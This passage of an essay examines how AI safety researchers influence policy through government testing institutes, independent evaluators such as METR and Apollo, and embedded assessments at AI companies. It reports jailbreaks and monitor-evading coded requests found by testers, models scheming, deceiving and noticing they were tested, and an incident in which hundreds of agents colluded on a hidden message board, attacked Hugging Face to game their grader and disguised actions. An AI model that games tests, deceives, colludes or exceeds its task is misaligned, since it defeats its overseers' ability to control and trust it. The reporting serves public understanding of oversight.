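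Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano as "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that President Biden's executive order on AI had assigned to NIST. He also sympathised with the measurement scientists, whose agency was used to well-grounded methods and now had to evaluate hypothetical dangers. He said Raimondo should reconsider if NIST's best scientists left.

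The government went ahead with Christiano's appointment about a month later. NIST's director said she was very pleased to welcome the new leaders. Ars Technica noted that the Department of Commerce did not comment on staffing, and it found no public statement from any NIST employee who was thinking of leaving. The threats may have been exaggerated, or Raimondo may have had the authority to ignore them. Christiano's supporters could cite his technical record, but his standing among people worried about extinction seems to have counted against him at NIST.

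### What testing changed

Both institutes needed the companies' consent to test their models. At Bletchley, nine leading AI companies had agreed to work with governments on testing models before and after release. By February 2024 the British institute had started testing models before release. It checked whether they could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, how they might affect society, and how well they could act without supervision, and it tried to break their safeguards. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. But neither institute could forbid a release, and the British government had said from the start that its institute was not a regulator.

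The first joint evaluation the institutes published, in November 2024, covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released the month before. The American testers used publicly known tricks to get past the model's safeguards and succeeded in most cases. The testers considered this weakness typical of AI systems at the time, so Anthropic had little reason to think its rivals were doing better.

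Later tests did change safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the American testers had found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer on a customer's behalf. The testers combined these flaws with an attack that tricked the AI, and could then take control of the agent's session about half the time and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic said the same month that government testers had hidden harmful requests in a coded form that its monitoring did not detect. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack instead of blocking that one example.

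These changes might have come later, or after an attack, if the government had not employed skilled testers. But both companies also wanted the flaws fixed. OpenAI would almost certainly have fixed a flaw that let criminals impersonate its customers, whoever had found it. It would be stronger evidence of influence if a company had delayed a profitable model or kept it off the market because of a government test.

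Irving recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that within days of his arrival in April 2024, officials asked him to comment on the wording of the Seoul commitments on safety frameworks, because they wanted the technical details to be right. This may have mattered, since a badly drafted promise is easier to evade, but governments had already decided to seek voluntary promises instead of passing a law.

Irving also wrote that the institute's test results for Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, had attracted wide attention in the British and other governments. He said he had seen research inform important policy choices in many other cases, most of them behind the scenes. Nobody outside government can check this claim. He was well placed to know, but he was also trying to recruit people to the institute when he wrote it.

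The institute's influence on the monitoring of AI agents is less clear. When it began research on controlling models that might act against their developers, no company had defences against such models, so the researchers had to simulate them. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both had monitors that review what their models have done. Irving was glad of this but did not claim the institute had caused it, and both companies had their own reasons to monitor their agents.

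### The American institute after Biden

The institute existed because Biden had ordered it, so it was vulnerable when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The next month Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he was not there to talk about AI safety. The administration was also planning cuts across federal agencies, which Fortune (2025) warned might end the institute because most of its employees were new and still on probation.

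In June 2025 the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept testing American models for dangerous capabilities and began publishing evaluations of Chinese ones. That September it reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The finding may well be sound, but it also suited an administration that wanted other countries to buy American AI. Elected officials had changed which questions the testers answered without having to interfere with the tests.

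In April 2026, CAISI's director, Collin Burns, had to resign after the White House realised that he had previously worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic since February over the military use of its models. Hogarth had counted experience at a frontier developer as an asset, but it led to Burns's departure.

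His successor, Chris Fall, had run research programmes for the Navy and the Department of Energy. He left in July after three months. An official said Fall's appointment had always been interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering, took over while he looked for a permanent replacement.

By then CAISI was testing unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Under Biden, Elon Musk's xAI had not joined the large companies that signed up to help the institute write its guidelines. CAISI therefore had wider cooperation under Trump, who disliked the language of AI safety, than when Biden created it.

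CAISI was still poorly funded. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. At $400,000 a year per tester, for example, that would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computing. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee in July that CAISI could use more money because the experts it needed could easily earn more in the private sector. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, had proposed a bill that would make CAISI permanent and give it $20 million a year, but FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* quotes him as saying that it needed closer to $100 million.

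CAISI's parent department, the Department of Commerce, does have the power to hurt a developer. In June 2026 it temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, according to a UPI report that Financial Express relayed. The reported cause was a dispute involving Anthropic's models and the Pentagon. The government was therefore willing to restrict a frontier developer, but it did so in a political dispute and, as far as the report shows, not because a model had failed a test.

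### Continuity in Britain

Britain also changed its government, in July 2024, but the new Labour ministers kept the institute the Conservatives had created. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or free speech. The Americans dropped the word "safety" four months later. Irving rose from research director to chief scientist and stayed for about two years. The institute's technical staff grew from 23 researchers in early 2024 to roughly 100, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*.

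The £100 million that the British government had put into the original taskforce helped, as did the institute's broad support. The institute had links to the security services, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Ministers who cared little about human extinction could still see the value of knowing whether a model would help someone attack a power station.

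The institute also funds alignment research through the Alignment Project, which provides grants and computing. OpenAI and Microsoft joined as supporters. The advisory board named by DSIT, Britain's technology department, includes Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These partnerships bring in money and expertise but make the institute partly dependent on companies whose models it tests. That creates a risk of capture, although nobody has shown that the institute has softened a result because of it.

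Irving's reasons for joining count against the view that safety researchers gain influence by working inside companies. After eight years in industry, he told TIME that even laboratories that want to put safety first cannot easily do so. At the time, he thought that moving to government meant giving up technical research to advise on policy, because the companies had the best models. He later called this belief a mistake. He wrote that safety teams at companies tend to choose from a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. In 2026 he announced that he would leave the institute for family reasons and start an alignment research nonprofit.

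### Who wrote the White House Accord?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was an obvious occasion for people with technical standing to influence national policy, if that standing gave them a say. Trump and six technology executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the one-page agreement on 29 September 2026, after months of incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The heads of Microsoft and several other companies attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

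Each company is supposed to set up four layers of control:

1. Technical controls monitor what models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets any problems fixed.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process.

The accord sets no penalties or deadlines and says only that its measures might become laws or regulations. It also doesn't create a government auditor or specify how to test a model, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards themselves, and none of the four layers gives CAISI a role.

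Mark Zuckerberg was the accord's main author. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation he had the previous week at a state dinner for the Chinese president, where he sat next to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which drew on reports by Semafor and Politico, Zuckerberg discussed some principles with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and sent a draft to the other executives before they met Trump. Huang gathered support for it, and two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

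Some of those unnamed officials may have had technical advice, but the published accounts of the drafting name no safety researcher and no one from CAISI. Zuckerberg had influence because he ran one of the largest technology companies and could talk to the Speaker over dinner. The accord contains no independent regulator modelled on the body that supervises American stockbrokers. Zuckerberg had told Trump in August that he opposed one, according to a Politico report relayed in 24h's *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*.

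Dario Amodei, who had helped write the 2017 RLHF paper, had the best claim of the executives to standing from applied safety work. Seventeen days before the signing, he had proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The accord's third layer is a looser version of that idea, so he or other safety researchers may have influenced the accord indirectly. But the accord contains nothing about slowing development, which was the main point of his essay. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

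Two of the four layers depend on a company's own staff, who can only get problems fixed if executives listen to them. Basu noted that while Sam Altman was presenting new products that day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before the first break-ins by its models.

### Testing without the power to act

Researchers such as Christiano and Irving could decide how governments measured danger, including which attacks to try, how to bring out a model's hidden abilities, and when to trust a result. But presidents, ministers and legislators decided whether a company had to act on the result, and in both countries they mostly relied on voluntary agreements. Even the American testing programme itself depended on an order that the next president could revoke.

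Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued after Vance's speech in Paris that such programmes are still worth building, because political interest in AI safety rises and falls and governments need to be ready when it rises. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, she recommended work that also serves other government goals, such as monitoring what AI can do, which helps with national security and industrial policy. She also advised preparing rules in advance, since a serious incident might suddenly create demand for them.

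Events in July 2026 partly supported her view. The day after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, Obernolte told Kratsios that the incident underscored the urgency of CAISI's mission. Congress could strengthen an existing body instead of creating one during a crisis. His committee had unanimously approved the bill the month before, so members of both parties already saw a use for government testing. A law that requires models to pass a test will also need people who can tell a good test from a bad one. Without them, legislators would have to trust whatever auditors the companies hired.

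But the capacity has to last until politicians want it, and CAISI lost two directors in three months. When the White House did respond to that summer's incidents, it had a working laboratory in the Department of Commerce but still chose an accord that left the companies to set their own standards. Obernolte's bill would protect CAISI from the next change of president and double its budget. Neither change would by itself require a company to hold back a model that failed a test.

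## Outside evaluators and their access to AI companies

Private evaluators test AI models and review safety claims without working for the developer or a government. They have even less formal power than the government institutes, and a developer can usually refuse them access. But developers do use their work, so evaluators' record can help show whether being useful to a company is enough to influence it without being employed there. If it is, evaluators should have changed some company decisions. If they haven't, the researchers who did gain influence may owe it to their jobs.

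### METR, from GPT-4 to the time horizon

The best-known evaluator, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), began as ARC Evals, a team within Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI. In early 2023 OpenAI let the team test GPT-4 before release, to see whether the model could keep itself running without human help, for example by earning money or copying itself to another computer. The team found the model couldn't, although it managed some of the steps. In one test the model got a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight.

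OpenAI didn't give the team the final version of GPT-4. The team also couldn't train the model further, which might have brought out abilities that ordinary prompting missed. The result was reassuring and OpenAI released the model that March, so nobody found out whether a worrying result would have delayed it.

The team became an independent nonprofit and took the name METR in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. In March 2025 it introduced the measure that made it widely known. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR works it out in three steps:

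1. It estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly by timing them. The first version used 170 tasks, mainly in software, which took people anything from a few seconds to many hours.
2. The model attempts the same tasks, usually several times each.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people need, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

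The curve has this form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the horizon is one hour and k is 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that anyone can rely on the model for an hour's work.

METR originally found that the horizon was doubling about every seven months. It later looked at nine benchmarks in fields such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving, and found generally similar rates of improvement, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Growth has since sped up. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

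AI developers, government researchers and forecasters have all used METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) used them to suggest that by 2027 AI systems might do tasks that take a person weeks. Britain's AI Security Institute used them in a 2026 study of how fast AI was improving at hacking. The forecasters Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead used them to estimate when AI would automate most research. The estimates probably caught on partly because a number of hours is easier to grasp than a score on a programming test.

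METR's standing rose as its time horizon measure became widely used. The day after the White House Accord, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about incidents involving AI agents. But forecasters and officials can use the measure without METR having any say in what a company does with the model measured. No company is known to have delayed a release because a model's time horizon was too long.

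### What companies gave and what they asked for

METR takes no payment for assessing companies' risks, but it accepts free access and usage credits from developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Donors cover its other costs, and in the six months to August 2026 METR raised commitments of about $71 million. It could therefore keep operating after a dispute with any one developer, but it would lose access to that developer's unreleased models. Without a company's help, METR can test only publicly available models, as it did with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025.

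The terms of access have varied a great deal, even for METR. For GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about how the model had been trained. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR said this condition applied to no other report on its website.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic asked METR to review its assessment of whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR (2025) received the unredacted assessment and an internal team's draft criticism of it, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines Anthropic's later assessment of the risk that AI would automate AI research. For that review, Anthropic supplied five passages it had removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen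 questions. A reviewer with this kind of access can find flaws in the company's argument but depends on the company for most of the facts.

METR got better access to information in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in one exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes four weeks of work on the danger that AI agents would act against the companies using them. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's posts as republished in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't check this statement, but METR's reputation would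 suffer if it were false.

Some of METR's work involves attacking AI companies' systems at their invitation. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents inside the company. In a similar exercise published that October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring systems. Both exercises found new weaknesses. Of METR's projects, these are the most likely to have changed something quickly, because a company can fix a weakness once it knows about it. But as with the flaws that government testers found, the companies wanted to fix these weaknesses anyway.

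### Apollo Research and the release decision

Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models deceive the people who train and use them. It came closer than METR to an open disagreement with a developer over a release. In May 2025 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that the model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against using it, even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice and released a later version that month. It said it had largely fixed the problem, which it attributed partly to leaving out a set of training data by mistake.

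Apollo's advice concerned a version that Anthropic did not release, so it cannot show whether Anthropic would have held back the finished product. Anthropic had also noticed similar behaviour itself. Still, Anthropic published a recommendation against its own model, which it would not have done if it wanted only praise from its evaluators.

Apollo was in a harder position with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It got access shortly before the release and found that the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Good behaviour then proves little, because the model may be behaving well only because it suspects a test. Apollo thought it would need much more time to design informative experiments, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model anyway. An evaluator with the right to delay a release could have asked for that time.

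Apollo's technical work has also brought it some access to policymakers. Its employee Charlotte Stix contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which many governments back.

### Six days at OpenAI

When OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it called in evaluators it already knew. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who had made the influence argument in 2021 and had since joined METR. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked with them under contract.

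Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms of their access to OpenAI in unusual detail. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had restricted access to the model mainly responsible for the behavior under investigation, so they could not query it. They also could not search the company's systems themselves.

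OpenAI limited the work to seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added one about the test the agents had been taking. The agreement excluded other questions that mattered at least as much:

- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern
- how training had produced the behaviour
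- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned repairs had worked

The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure was also out of bounds.

Repeat visits gave the investigators far more evidence. On the first two visits, they had about 285 records of agents at work, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided a fuller set, and they ended with about 1,300 records and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

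They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had set up a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given a task that was impossible to complete as instructed and were looking for a way to fool the program that would mark their work. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marking worked, and less to steal answers. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. At least 7% of the records contained actions that the agents had disguised, though only in small experiments.

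The investigators could not read most of this themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often accepted the attackers' account without question. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

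OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. The private version had over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They said they had also corrected and edited the text in response to OpenAI's comments, and that they stood by their conclusions. A reader of the LessWrong edition blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash.

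OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day. It says that the company now monitors the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it trains or tests the model with tools. The company also cut risky work off from the internet more thoroughly and started training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken.

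It is hard to credit the investigators with any of these changes. OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack nine days before it agreed terms with METR, and was already investigating. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside work informed the company's own analysis, but gives no example. The new training for broken tasks fits what the investigators found, but OpenAI's researchers had seen the same records.

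The public gained more, because the investigation meant outsiders did not have to rely on OpenAI alone to learn how many agents took part and why. But they still had to rely on OpenAI alone to learn who had ignored what. OpenAI itself disclosed that one of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May, weeks before the attack.

### The promise of employee-level access

After Amodei's September essay, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take in outside evaluators, who were supposed to have access like an employee's. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. OpenAI said they should have editorial independence, and published principles, one of which would give a company time to fix problems before evaluators made them public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

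Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* cited two people familiar with the private talks, who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

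One of the sources said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced terms for METR that come close to what Amodei had promised, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November and gave them much less access.

| Evaluator | Host and length | Subject | Main conditions |
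|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic, since October 2026 | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with office space and internal access; no customer data or details of model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio | Anthropic, early stage | Chemical and biological weapons section of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
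| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic, early stage | Tests of models' abilities and behaviour | Anthropic pays; more limited access than METR's |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI, four months | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff; OpenAI approves whom they talk to; two public reports, with redactions of confidential material |
| METR | OpenAI, first phase | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities, but within that one run |
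| Transluce | OpenAI, six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Approved models, documents and researchers; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

METR appears in the table twice. Its competence and reputation were the same at both companies, but Anthropic gave it something like a job, while OpenAI limited it to one training run. METR's standing may have got it access to both companies, but the companies decided how much access it had.

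OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than the one METR had proposed. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to its staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

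Apollo cannot publish something an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomed the programme and thought all four evaluators were good choices, but he pointed out that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

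In October OpenAI dismissed three researchers who, by Zvi's account, were closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation. Two of them believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees more reluctant to volunteer information to Apollo.

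Several parts of both programmes are still only plans. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but not on its scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the present arrangement as a pilot. Transluce hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with access to information on how test results affect releases, the subject most important to the argument about influence. Anthropic was still in talks with other evaluators in October, including Hugging Face. METR has published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report since it began working inside the company, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet announced changing a decision because of an embedded evaluator.

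### What an insider knows

If employees know far more than outsiders, safety researchers have a strong reason to join an AI company, whatever they think of its products. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, tried to measure the difference in knowledge in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), written with help from his colleague Anders.

He compared two hypothetical ways to learn more. He could take a job at a frontier developer and see the private information that an employee normally sees, or he could have a crystal ball that showed him everything he would know some number of months from now as an outsider, including rumours. He estimated that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if the crystal ball showed him 2.5 months ahead, which was close to the median view of the company staff he asked.

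He reached it by considering three kinds of knowledge:

- **Safety practice.** He thought insiders had their most important advantage here. They know how companies train models to behave, what goes wrong, and how managers react to bad news.
- **What models can do.** This advantage has shrunk. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, but competition now pushes companies to release models soon after testing them.
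- **Technical methods.** He thought these mattered least, because models that anyone can download are not far behind and most technical secrets have little bearing on safety.

The figure is a guess, as Shlegeris makes clear, and it describes his own situation. He talks to company researchers all the time and sometimes hears things that sound like leaks. A doctoral student in a city without an AI company might need a crystal ball that sees much further. The estimate also leaves out other benefits of working at a company, such as early use of the best models for research. Shlegeris expects the gap to widen if AI starts to speed up AI research, because the leading company would then have less reason to release its models and two months would contain far more progress.

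A 2.5-month head start adds fairly little to the influence argument. A well-connected outsider can nearly keep up with AI developments, so the case for taking a company job has to rest more on what an employee can change. But Shlegeris keeps up partly through friends inside the companies, and he would hear less if everyone like him stayed outside.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, as saying that many researchers believe they must join industry to work on the most advanced models. He said some feel their research is less relevant without access to these models. Yet some company employees reported having little more access than academics do, so the belief may draw more people into industry than the difference in access justifies.

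Researchers who join AI companies can lose some freedom to speak. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Nonprofits such as Apollo and Redwood offer more freedom but less computing power. This evidence comes from interviews, and nobody has counted how many researchers took a company job to get access to its models, but it suggests that companies could keep more safety researchers independent by giving outsiders better access.

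### Do evaluators soften their findings?

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that evaluators face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest. Companies choose who examines them, and an evaluator who embarrasses one may not be invited back. The field is also small enough that most people in it know one another, and METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier developers.

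The clearest evidence of this pressure comes from METR itself, in a footnote to the Hugging Face report. Wijk and colleagues wrote there that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators after the next incident, and this affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. They deserve credit for disclosing this, which few auditors would do, but the disclosure also confirms what the critics suspected.

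Nobody has shown that METR or Apollo suppressed or reversed a finding, and the report on 700 agents attacking another company was unflattering. Dependence on AI companies probably affects which questions evaluators get to ask more than what they report. For example, the agreement with OpenAI did not cover its handling of the early warnings, so there was no conclusion on that question for OpenAI to soften.

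An evaluator's reputation can also make a company look more trustworthy. OpenAI presented its four appointments as fulfilling its promise in the White House Accord, and readers of the announcement could easily assume that outsiders had inspected the whole company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the evaluators would examine and had set different terms for each.

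Even an evaluator with no restrictions might give false comfort, because the tests are weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure that results are good evidence of how a model behaves outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems grow more complex.

Evaluators' best protection so far is the right to publish. If METR can tell the public that it disagrees with a redaction, Anthropic has to weigh the benefit of keeping the information secret against the bad publicity. This protection is weaker when the public does not know what to ask about. It is also not available to every evaluator, since SecureBio and Transluce do not have the same right.

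Having several clients also helps. METR has worked with five large developers, so if one shut it out, people would notice and ask why. But there are only a handful of frontier developers. One of Reuters' sources said the negotiators had also discussed barring evaluators embedded in one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on a single host.

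Taking money from AI companies can also create a conflict of interest, which METR avoids by refusing payment. Faculty's parent company, Accenture, has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and Anthropic is paying for the evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported this alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. But only evaluators with generous donors can refuse payment, and those donors mostly belong to the same circle of people worried about catastrophic risk.

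Laws could remove some of this dependence. Illinois will require outside audits of large AI developers from 2028. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice have already committed to using independent evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, started an institute called AVERI in January 2026 to work out what a proper audit would involve. Its founding paper sets out four levels of assurance, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

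An auditor whom the company picks and pays is not independent, even if the law requires the audit. The Indian state of Gujarat required factories to have pollution audits but let them choose and pay their auditors. In a study published in 2013, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different arrangement in a randomly chosen group of factories. Auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that their measurements might be repeated. They were 80% less likely than the usual auditors to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

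## Research and advocacy kept apart from products

Unlike evaluators, government testers and the researchers who developed RLHF, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley never offered developers anything they could use. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, under another name, to build superhuman AI himself. He soon concluded that such a system would probably kill everyone, and the institute turned to the mathematics of idealised agents. Yudkowsky still helped to bring two of the leading AI companies into existence, which suggests that people can influence these companies without improving their products.

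### How DeepMind and OpenAI began

In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor, according to DT Next. Thiel was already a donor to Yudkowsky's institute. The investment also depended on Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, who knew that Thiel loved chess and spent a year preparing for their meeting. Business Insider recounts that Hassabis talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight at a party in Thiel's house. Thiel agreed to see the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

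At least one DeepMind founder came to believe in powerful AI without Yudkowsky's help. Shane Legg told TIME that more than two decades ago, after reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, he first estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. DeepMind would probably still have existed without the introduction, but it might have had to wait longer for money.

Yudkowsky's ideas, and those of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, had more to do with the founding of OpenAI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that an AI much more capable than people would be hard to control and might take over the world to achieve its goals. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called it a "dense meditation", but it became a bestseller. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and warned that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The following February,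 Altman called it "the best thing I've seen on this topic" in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) and repeated one of its main points, that an AI might wipe out humanity without ill will, because people were using resources it needed. In a sequel, he thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director.

Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI that December. On 3 February 2023, eight years after his essay, Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He added that Yudkowsky had interested many of them in artificial general intelligence, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted With Panicked AI Researcher?* (2023) reproduces the tweet. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, and DT Next both cite Altman's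 remark as proof of Yudkowsky's importance, so neither independently confirms it.

Altman may have been teasing a critic, since Yudkowsky was by then telling interviewers that companies like OpenAI were going to get everyone killed. The 2015 essay is much harder to dismiss, because Altman wrote it before he had an AI company to defend. But it doesn't show that he would have acted differently without Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In *My path to OpenAI*, Brockman recalls Altman telling him that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman ran, had been thinking about setting up an AI laboratory. Musk also distrusted Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. The warnings about superintelligence were probably necessary to Musk's decision, and perhaps to Altman's, but they were not the only motive.

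Altman had read about a danger and acted on it, which did not require Yudkowsky to have access to him or to OpenAI. In December 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could remember, the two had never met. He had no post at OpenAI and had not given it any technique.

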